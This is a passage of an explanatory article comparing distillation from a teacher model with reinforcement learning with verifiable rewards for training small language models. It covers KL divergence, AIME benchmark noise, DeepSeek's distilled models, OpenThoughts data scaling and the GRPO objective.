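# Training small language models: distillation from a teacher versus reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

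## What is being compared, and the concepts needed

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Once a small model has learned the basics of language, developers have two main ways to make it better at a task such as mathematics or programming. In distillation, they train it to imitate a stronger model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they have it attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforce whatever led to correct answers. Several newer methods combine elements of both, and researchers disagree about which approach gives the most improvement for the money.

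"Small" has no agreed definition. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, defines a small model as one that runs on ordinary consumer hardware fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 that meant most models under 10 billion parameters. Research on training methods covers models from about 0.5 billion to about 32 billion parameters, so two results about "small" models may involve models that differ in size by a factor of 60.

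People usually choose small models because they cost less to run. The NVIDIA paper estimates that serving a model of 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. A small model can also run on the user's own device. *TinyLLM* (2025), which covers models under 3 billion parameters, says this avoids network delays, the need for a constant connection, risks to private data and ongoing cloud bills.

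Small models tend to lack breadth. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) describe a one-billion-parameter model they built almost entirely for mathematics. It solves competition problems about as well as some models 30 times its size, but when asked to explain photosynthesis in simple terms, it began to describe cell division.

All the methods compared here belong to a late stage of a model's making. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from an AI company, divides the process into three stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text gives a model language and general knowledge. Mid-training adds knowledge of a particular field, such as code or a company's documents. Post-training then draws out specific behaviour, such as following instructions or working through a mathematics problem. This last stage can matter enormously. After pre-training,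 Limite got 17% of its answers right on a 2026 mathematics competition, even when the prompt pushed it to reason first; after post-training it got 94%. (Part of the gain came from room to think: the early test cut answers off at 8,192 tokens and the final one at 126,976.)

### Tokens, attempts and verifiers

A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which for Limite has about 150,000 entries. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. The software draws one token from it, adds the token to the text, and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same model can answer the same question differently each time. One complete answer is an attempt, or rollout. Attempts at hard problems are long. Limite's averaged nearly 30,000 tokens on the 2026 competition.

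The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect worked solutions and adjust the model to make each token of a solution more probable, given the tokens before it. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The penalty is about 0.1 for a token assigned 90% and about 4.6 for one assigned 1%, so the least probable tokens cause most of the change.

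People can write the solutions, but often a stronger model, called the teacher, writes them for the model in training, called the student. The student can learn from the teacher's text alone or from the teacher's token probabilities as well. Prignano and colleagues used both, recording the teacher's 32 highest token probabilities at every position. Probabilities carry more information because the text shows only the token the teacher sampled, not the alternatives that were nearly as likely. However, developers can use text without access to the teacher's internals.

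RLVR needs no worked solutions, only a verifier: a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives compilers, unit tests and mathematics engines as examples. The simplest verifier extracts the final answer, compares it with the known one, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then aims to maximise the average reward, which *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) writes as

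$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a problem from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an attempt by the model $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, and $r$ is the verifier's reward. The model is usually trained with a policy gradient, an update that makes the tokens of better-rewarded attempts more probable and those of worse ones less probable. One widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt relative to others at the same problem. This kind of verifier checks only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still gets the full reward.

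### Who writes the text, and how often it gets a score

The main methods differ in two ways. The first is who writes the text the student trains on. The data is on-policy if the current student writes it and off-policy otherwise. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) applies this strictly, counting even text from an earlier version of the student as off-policy. Training is looser in practice. In their first reinforcement learning run, Prignano and colleagues made an average of 19 updates for each version of the model that generated attempts, so most of the training text came from a slightly outdated student.

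Training signals also differ in how often they score the text. A verifier gives a sparse signal, with one score for a whole attempt. If a 30,000-token attempt fails, the score doesn't show where it went wrong. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment. A teacher can give a dense signal, with a separate score for each token.

Thinking Machines compares the options to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won. Imitating a teacher's solutions is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions where a novice gets stuck. The company prefers a coach who grades each of the novice's moves.

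| Method | Who writes the text | How often it gets a score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation (including fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions) | Teacher | Every token | The teacher's tokens or probabilities |
| RLVR | Student | Once per attempt | Verifier |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Every token | A teacher, usually a stronger model |
| Self-distillation | Student | Every token | The same model, given extra information such as a solution or an error message |

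A model can also be trained on text it did not generate, with one judgement per answer. Prignano and colleagues used a short stage of preference training on pairs of answers, with the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

The methods can be more alike than the names of their algorithms suggest. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and the update uses no baseline, meaning that it does not subtract an expected reward. Wrong attempts then contribute nothing, and the basic policy gradient raises the probability of every token in the correct ones. Prignano and colleagues show that this changes the model in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on the student's own correct attempts. This kind of reinforcement learning differs from imitating a teacher in that the student writes the text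 it learns from.

### Forward and reverse KL

Distillation needs a measure of how far the student is from the teacher. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which depends on the direction in which one takes it. Write $T_j$ and $S_j$ for the probabilities that teacher and student give to option $j$:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_j T_j \ln\frac{T_j}{S_j} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_j S_j \ln\frac{S_j}{T_j}$$

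Forward KL averages the disagreement between teacher and student over outputs the teacher would produce, and reverse KL averages it over outputs the student would produce. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text is equivalent to minimizing forward KL, because its average loss equals the forward KL plus a constant that depends only on the teacher.

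An example shows why the direction matters. A teacher assigns equally high probability to two good continuations of a solution and low probability to a poor one, and neither of two students matches this distribution.

| | Good option 1 | Good option 2 | Poor option | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
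| Student B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Student A covers both good options but takes the poor one three times in ten. This error hardly affects forward KL, which weights it by the teacher's probability of taking the poor option, only 0.01. Under reverse KL the same error contributes $0.30 \times \ln 30 \approx 1.02$, which outweighs all the other terms. Student B takes one good option almost every time and almost never takes the other. This adds a large term to forward KL, $0.495 \times \ln 49.5 \approx 1.93$, but has little effect on reverse KL. So A ranks first under forward KL and B ranks first under reverse KL. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, the common names for these tendencies.

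Neither ranking is simply right, because Student B will make fewer mistakes on a single try but will use the same method nearly every time, which is a handicap if that method fails.

A developer who compares the student and teacher token by token can use either direction of KL on either model's text. Discussions of distillation often conflate these two choices because on-policy distillation commonly uses reverse KL, but Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, treat them separately. Their experiments suggest that students from on-policy distillation tend to have narrower distributions because of reverse KL, not because they train on their own text. They also prove that the direction makes almost no difference when the student starts close to the teacher and is able to match it. That condition may well fail with a small student and a much larger teacher.

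### AIME and how researchers score it

Most of the experiments measure progress on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The Mathematical Association of America holds it every year for school students who did very well in an earlier round. Each paper has 15 questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. That format suits a verifier because checking an answer takes one comparison and a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries. There are two papers a year, AIME I and AIME II. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026*, a ready-made version of the test for AI models, combines them into 30 problems.

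With only thirty problems, solving one more adds 3.3 percentage points, and because models draw their tokens at random, chance alone can change a score by several problems. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Published results at the time used between 1 and 64 attempts per problem. The team also retested several 1.5-billion-parameter models whose developers had reported gains from further training, and found that the gains were within the starting model's random variation. They recommend at least 10 runs.

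Many researchers now average scores over 32 attempts per problem. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) repeated such evaluations with new seeds and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME, so a one-point gap between two methods is weak evidence that one is better. Averaging also cannot correct for differences in difficulty between years, so scores are comparable only on the same year's AIME. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 62.5% on AIME 2024, 45.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.0% on AIME 2026.

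The average over attempts estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and it can be much higher. The 4-billion-parameter model that got 55.0% of its attempts right on AIME 2026 solved 80.0% of the problems at least once in eight tries. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved nearly all of them in eight tries ($1 - 0.45^8 \approx 99.8\%$), so it must have almost always failed on some problems. Pass@1 matters to a user who asks once, while pass@k matters when a verifier can pick out the correct attempt. Pass@k also gives a rough idea of how many problems can yield a reward in reinforcement learning, since a problem the model never solves yields none. But pass@k is noisier than pass@1. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) measured one model on AIME 2024 in 16 separate batches of eight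 attempts per problem, and the standard deviation was 2.0 points for pass@1 and 5.5 for pass@8.

By late 2026 the best small models were scoring close to the maximum on AIME, a mathematics competition. Prignano and colleagues report 94.0% on AIME 2026 for Limite and 93.9% for VibeThinker-3B, a model three times as large, with standard errors of about half a point. On a harder competition, the February 2026 Harvard–MIT tournament, the same two models scored 83.6% and 79.0%, so models that tie on AIME can still differ in ability.

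### The four positions

Researchers who want a better small model give four different answers about where to spend their effort:

- Train on a teacher's written solutions, because a stronger model has already found good ways to solve the problems and copying them is simple and stable.
- Run reinforcement learning on the small model itself, because it then learns from its own mistakes and no teacher's ability sets the limit.
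- Have a teacher grade the student's own attempts token by token, because the student then gets detailed guidance in the situations it actually reaches.
- Let the model produce its own detailed feedback, because a model that has seen the solution or an error message can often tell where its earlier attempt went wrong, without help from a stronger one.

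## The case for training on a stronger model's written solutions

Large models can already solve the training problems, and their solutions are text that anyone can store, filter, share and train on. Fine-tuning a small model on that text needs no verifier during training and none of the trial and error of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concluded in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that small models that rely on large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still perform worse than distilled ones.

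The company also found that models trained on a good teacher model's solutions consistently beat models trained on human-written data. One likely reason is that people tend to leave checking and backtracking out of their written solutions, so a model trained on those solutions has no examples of either to learn from.

### From matching probabilities to training on text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked mainly with classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of categories. They observed that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers carry information. A model shown an image of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a very small probability, but that probability is still many times larger than the one it gives "carrot". A student trained only on the label "BMW" doesn't receive this information.

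Very small probabilities hardly affect the loss, however, so Hinton and colleagues flattened the distribution with a temperature, $\tau$. If $v_i$ is the teacher's raw score for category $i$, the softened probability is

$$T_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{e^{v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose the raw scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 1. At the normal temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.2% and 0.01%. At a temperature of 5 they are 68%, 21% and 11%, and the student can easily pick up the ranking. With $S_i^{(\tau)}$ for the student's probabilities at the same temperature, the loss is

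$$L = -\tau^2 \sum_i T_i^{(\tau)} \ln S_i^{(\tau)} \;-\; \lambda \ln S_c^{(1)}$$

The first term trains the student to match the teacher, and the second, with a small weight $\lambda$, trains it to predict the correct category $c$. Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's effect on the student by a factor of about $\tau^2$, so multiplying by $\tau^2$ compensates. After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1.

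Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits, and a smaller one that made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against the unseen digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

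Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the idea over to machine translation, where the output is a whole sentence. Their word-level loss compares the two models' next-word probabilities at every position $t$ of a reference translation $y$ of the sentence $x$:

$$L_{\text{word}} = -\sum_t \sum_k T(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \ln S(k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $k$ runs over the vocabulary. Their sequence-level loss compares the probabilities of complete outputs:

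$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{y} T(y \mid x) \, \ln S(y \mid x)$$

This second sum is too large to compute directly, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{94}$ possible sentences of 20 words. Kim and Rush replaced the sum with a single sentence, an approximation to the teacher's most probable translation. They found it with beam search, which keeps only the few best partial sentences at each step. In one language pair, that sentence had an average probability of just 1.3% under the teacher. The best student still translated nearly as well as its teacher, and ran ten times faster.

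Developers of reasoning models now usually draw the teacher's solutions at random, an option that Kim and Rush mentioned in a footnote. Random samples have a clearer justification, because the sum is an average over the teacher's outputs:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim T}\,[-\ln S(y \mid x)]$$

The average of $-\ln S(y \mid x)$ over sampled solutions is therefore an unbiased estimate of the full loss. A solution's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so $-\ln S(y \mid x)$ is the sum of the token penalties in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the teacher writes "so" 70% of the time and "but" 30% of the time at some point in a solution. Over many samples, 70% of the penalties at that point are for "so" and 30% are for "but", which gives the same loss as recording the two probabilities.

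Training on written solutions gives the student a noisy picture of the teacher's probabilities. Two long solutions almost never pass through exactly the same text, so the student usually sees only one token sampled from the teacher at each point. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, describe how this can move the student away from the teacher. If the teacher gives a token a 10% probability and the student already gives it 40%, training on a solution containing that token raises the student's probability further. Samples with other tokens at that point would correct this on average, but a real dataset may contain none.

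The estimate is also biased unless the samples follow the teacher's own probabilities, and developers often sample at a lower temperature to get safer text. Yan and colleagues drew 50,000 mathematics solutions from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at each of two temperatures, 0.6 and 1.0, and trained a 4-billion-parameter student on each set. The samples drawn at 1.0 were harder for the student to fit, but the student trained on them scored higher, by 1.4 points on AIME 2024 and 4.2 on AIME 2025. These differences are small, because each test has 30 problems and the gains amount to less than half a problem and a little over one.

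Written solutions are a noisy training signal, but developers can use any teacher to produce them, even one with a different tokenizer from the student's.

### How DeepSeek made its distilled models

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, in January 2025, together with six smaller models distilled from it. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company proceeded as follows:

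1. It took a version of the large model that had been through a first stage of reinforcement learning, and had it write several solutions to each problem in a large collection.
2. It kept only the correct solutions. Rules checked the answers where possible. For other problems, an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each answer with a reference.
3. It threw out reasoning that was hard to read because it mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 solutions remained.
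4. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual questions, partly from DeepSeek-V3's own training data.
5. It fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the whole collection, going through it two or three times.

The collection contained roughly 4.3 billion tokens, and about half of the examples were mathematics. DeepSeek gave the distilled models no reinforcement learning of their own because it wanted to show what distillation could do alone, though it expected reinforcement learning to help substantially.

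| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but GPT-4o was not a reasoning model and stayed far ahead of that student in science and programming. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the 1.5B and 7B students started from versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics, while the two larger ones started from general versions.

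### Imitation against reinforcement learning at 32 billion parameters

DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could do as well through reinforcement learning alone. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, which was also the starting model for its 32-billion-parameter student, on mathematics, programming and science problems for over 10,000 steps. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, so the model made more than five million attempts. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the distilled model. It also scored lower on graduate science (55.0% against 62.1%) and programming (40.2% against 57.2%).

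This is a good comparison in some ways. Both models started from the same parameters, the same company trained both, and the gap on AIME is nearly eight problems out of 30, with 64 attempts per problem, which is too large to be explained by chance. But the comparison leaves out most of the compute that imitation requires, because the teacher has to be trained first.

DeepSeek reported that building its large reasoning models took 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at rental prices, not counting the pre-training of the base model. Of that, 101,000 hours went into DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning alone and then used to write the first training examples for DeepSeek-R1. Creating the fine-tuning datasets took only 5,000 hours. So the good solutions in the distillation data came from a large reinforcement learning effort on a much larger model. In the experiment, 32-billion-parameter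 models gained more from training on those solutions than from a similar reinforcement learning effort of their own.

The need to train a teacher first may not matter to a developer choosing a method. DeepSeek used one collection of solutions for six students and then published the teacher, so the next team pays nothing for the teacher's training. The need matters a great deal for the field as a whole, since imitation can't produce the first strong teacher. DeepSeek accepted this and wrote that going further may still take more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

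The 47.0% also came from a single recipe from early 2025, and later recipes improved on it. For example, DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, reached 50% from the same base model. The starting model seems to matter at least as much as the recipe. In early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, DeepSeek saw no meaningful gains on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Yet in a separate run, reinforcement learning brought Qwen2-Math-7B to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. That is still far below the 55.5% of the distilled 7B model, though the distilled model started from a newer model.

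Finally, a developer can use both methods. Thinking Machines cites a result from the Qwen3 team, which used reinforcement learning to raise an already distilled 8-billion-parameter model from 55.0% to 67.6% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's own 32B student might also have scored above 72.6% with reinforcement learning.

### How much more data helps

In *OpenThoughts*, the largest open study of training on a stronger model's solutions, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran over 1,000 experiments to find out which solutions make the best training data. In most of them, they changed one step in preparing the data, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 solutions, and compared the results on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

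Some of their findings go against common practice. Questions from one or two good sources worked better than a mixture of 16. Sampling 16 solutions to each question worked about as well as collecting new questions, so their final 1.2 million examples cover only around 75,000 questions. Removing wrong answers, as DeepSeek had done, brought no clear benefit. In an earlier version of their data, this filtering lowered a 7B student's average from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32B student's from 62.1% to 64.5%. A possible explanation is that much of the reasoning in a failed solution is still sound, and that a filter removes the hardest problems first.

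The successive versions of the dataset show how much such choices matter. All the students here have 7 billion parameters:

| Training data | Solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 0 | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| Bespoke-Stratos, the predecessor | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| OpenThoughts, first version | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% |
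| OpenThoughts3, a part | 100,000 | 54.3% | 41.0% |
| OpenThoughts3, all | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% |

Training on 100,000 solutions from the third version gave far better results than training on slightly more from the first, and about the same result on AIME 2025 as training on a million from the second. One of the improvements was a change of teacher, from DeepSeek-R1 to the smaller QwQ-32B.

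Within a single recipe, the gains follow a fairly regular pattern. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3 and got 60% on AIME 2024. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of prompts $n$:

$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

The company extrapolated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts. That is five times the data for 10 more points, which makes $b$ about 14, or a little over 4 points per doubling. The last two rows of the table give nearly the same rate, with a gain of 14.7 points for 12 times the data.

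Because the curve is logarithmic, the score rises quickly at first and then slows, with each further gain of 4 points taking twice as much training as the one before. Thinking Machines estimated that training the student on 2 million prompts would take $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, and that having a 32-billion-parameter teacher write the solutions would take another $3.4 \times 10^{21}$. It also roughly estimated that the student's training alone would take about as much compute as the reinforcement learning run that brought the Qwen3 model to 67.6%. At that level, imitation would therefore take more compute than reinforcement learning unless someone else had already generated the solutions.

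The curve must also flatten eventually. Guha and colleagues saw scores on two easier mathematics tests level off at around a million examples. Their curves also had dips and jumps that retraining and retesting on the same data did not fully explain. Yan and colleagues doubled a dataset from 50,000 to 100,000 solutions, and their scores did not improve on AIME 2024 and rose 2.8 points on AIME 2025. They suspect that their 4-billion-parameter student could not learn any more of the variety in the teacher's solutions. They may be right, but a shortfall of a few points from one doubling is weak evidence of a limit.

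With enough data, imitation can match reinforcement learning in 7B models. OpenThinker3-7B, the student trained on all of OpenThoughts3, averaged 55.3% over 12 tests. Two 7B models that other teams trained by reinforcement learning, starting from DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, averaged 52.9% and 51.6%. But those two were trained on far fewer examples, and one scored slightly higher on AIME 2024. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, warn against reading much into such comparisons, because released models often differ in training signal, reasoning style and computing budget at once.

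### The objection that students copy only the style

An older objection is that imitation is shallow. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) studied small open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned to sound like ChatGPT, and human raters liked their answers about as much as ChatGPT's. But they hardly improved on tests of knowledge and accuracy, except at tasks that the training data covered heavily.

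The later results answer much of this objection. A model can't get an AIME problem right by sounding confident, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 15.0% to 69.0% on AIME 2024 through imitation alone. The training text was mainly what changed. The student models of 2023 copied finished answers, while the later ones copied thousands of tokens of working, including false starts and checks.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) found that a small model's gain from fine-tuning on stronger models' solutions came almost entirely from the written reasoning, not the answers. Llama-3.2-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, solved 0.8% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on questions and answers alone raised this to 3.4%. Fine-tuning on the written reasoning of three commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview,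 raised it to between 52% and 55%.

On MATH, a harder collection, training on reasoning had a much smaller advantage over training on answers alone. Answers alone raised the student's score from 1.0% to 11.3%, and reasoning raised it to between 12.1% and 16.3%, depending on the teacher. The 3-billion-parameter student apparently learned to set out its work in steps, which is enough for most school problems, without becoming much better at difficult mathematics. In a sense it is still imitating the teacher's style, but setting out the steps helps it get the answer right.

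The objection is stronger for knowledge. Guha and colleagues also tested their students on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by subject experts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.7% before training and 10.2% after training on 1.2 million examples, and scores did not consistently rise or fall with the amount of data. Worked solutions can show a model how to use information it has already learned, but they are a slow way to teach it facts.

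### Distilled models in 2026

Students have improved quickly since DeepSeek's first set. Later in 2025, the company distilled an updated DeepSeek-R1 into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 86% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the earlier 32-billion-parameter student.

In January 2026, Yan and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud released DASD-4B-Thinking, a model with 4 billion parameters. It scored 88.5% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025 after training on 448,000 examples, a little over a third of the number in OpenThoughts3. It also scored 68.4% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 62.1% for DeepSeek's 32B student.

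The team attributes the result to a better choice of training text. It looked for solutions to which the teacher, gpt-oss-120b, assigned a high probability and the student a low one, because it thought the student had most to learn from these. It trained the student first on samples drawn at a low temperature, which are more uniform and easier to learn, then on more varied ones. But the student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had already been through post-training and was a much stronger starting point than the Qwen2.5 models of the earlier experiments, so the improved scores can't all be credited to the new method.

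DASD-4B-Thinking's training also went beyond pure imitation. In a short last stage, the student wrote the beginning of a solution, the teacher finished it, and the student trained on the teacher's part. This was meant to prepare the student for its own mistakes, which a teacher's text never contains. Limite's training moved further from the original recipe, since it also used the teacher's probabilities and reinforcement learning.

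## The case for reinforcement learning on the small model itself

Reinforcement learning needs only problems with known answers, whereas imitation needs a stronger model that has already solved them. Supporters of reinforcement learning hold that a small model can learn from such problems directly. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) accept that distillation is efficient and stable, and that leading companies prefer it for small models for this reason. But they argue that the teacher's ability limits the student, so more data and longer training eventually stop helping. A verifier sets no such limit, because it rewards any correct answer, including one that no teacher would have found. They also think that reinforcement learning on small models is much less fragile than its reputation suggests.

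### From a checked answer to an update

A verifier returns a single number, while training has to change a billion or more parameters. The policy gradient connects the two. The average reward on a problem $x$ is the sum, over every possible attempt $y$, of the attempt's probability times its reward:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Training should move the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, which is its gradient, $\nabla J$. The reward for a given attempt doesn't depend on the parameters, since the verifier is a separate program. Only the probabilities do:

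$$\nabla J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible attempts. But the gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla \ln \pi_\theta = \nabla \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, so $\pi_\theta \nabla \ln \pi_\theta$ can stand in for $\nabla \pi_\theta$. The sum then becomes an average over the model's own attempts, which a few samples are enough to estimate:

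$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

As in supervised fine-tuning, the logarithm of the whole text's probability is a sum over its tokens $y_t$:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\,r(x,y)\sum_t \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Each term in the inner sum is the direction that makes one token more probable. Training therefore means generating attempts, checking them, and raising the probability of every token in proportion to its attempt's reward.

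With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong attempts have no effect unless the update subtracts a baseline $b$ from the reward. The baseline leaves the average direction alone, because the probabilities of all attempts always add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to 0:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,b\,\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The difference $r-b$ is the advantage. If $b$ is the model's average success rate on the problem, correct attempts have a positive advantage and wrong ones a negative one, so the model learns from both. A good baseline $b$ also makes the gradient estimate less noisy.

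### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward. That network is typically as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it, which roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training, according to Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. Instead, GRPO samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem and compares each one's reward $r_i$ with the rest:

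$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is $2/8 = 0.25$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages add up to zero. Other results give other weights:

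| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The rarer outcome gets the larger weight, so a lone success on a hard problem has a strong effect. (If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.)

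GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. In a correct attempt of 5,000 tokens, each token gets +1.73, even those in a false start that the model later abandoned. If a wrong attempt was sound until its last line, the sound part gets −0.58 along with the mistake. GRPO relies on averaging over a large number of attempts to distinguish useful steps from the rest, since useful steps should appear more often in correct attempts.

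Generating attempts is slow, so developers usually make several updates with each batch. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the attempts. GRPO tracks the difference with a ratio, $\rho_i$, which is the attempt's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the full objective, which training maximises, as

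$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest limit. The formula uses one ratio for the whole attempt, but common implementations calculate one for each token. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token from a correct attempt that started at a probability of 10% gets no further push up from that batch once it passes 12%. A token from a wrong attempt that started at the same probability gets no further push down once it falls below 8%. This stops the model from changing too much based on a few attempts.

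Many developers now set the upper limit higher than the lower one, a technique known as "clip higher". With the standard limit, a token with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2% per batch, while a token at 90% can reach 100%. Raising the upper limit gives unlikely tokens more room to grow, which helps the model keep exploring.

The last term, weighted by $\beta$, is an optional penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the starting model. It is the reverse KL with the reference in the teacher's place. DeepSeek estimates it from the model's own attempts as $u-\ln u-1$, where $u$ is the attempt's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current model. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the current model has doubled an attempt's probability, $u=0.5$ and the penalty before weighting is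 0.19.

### Three ways to train the same 1.5B model

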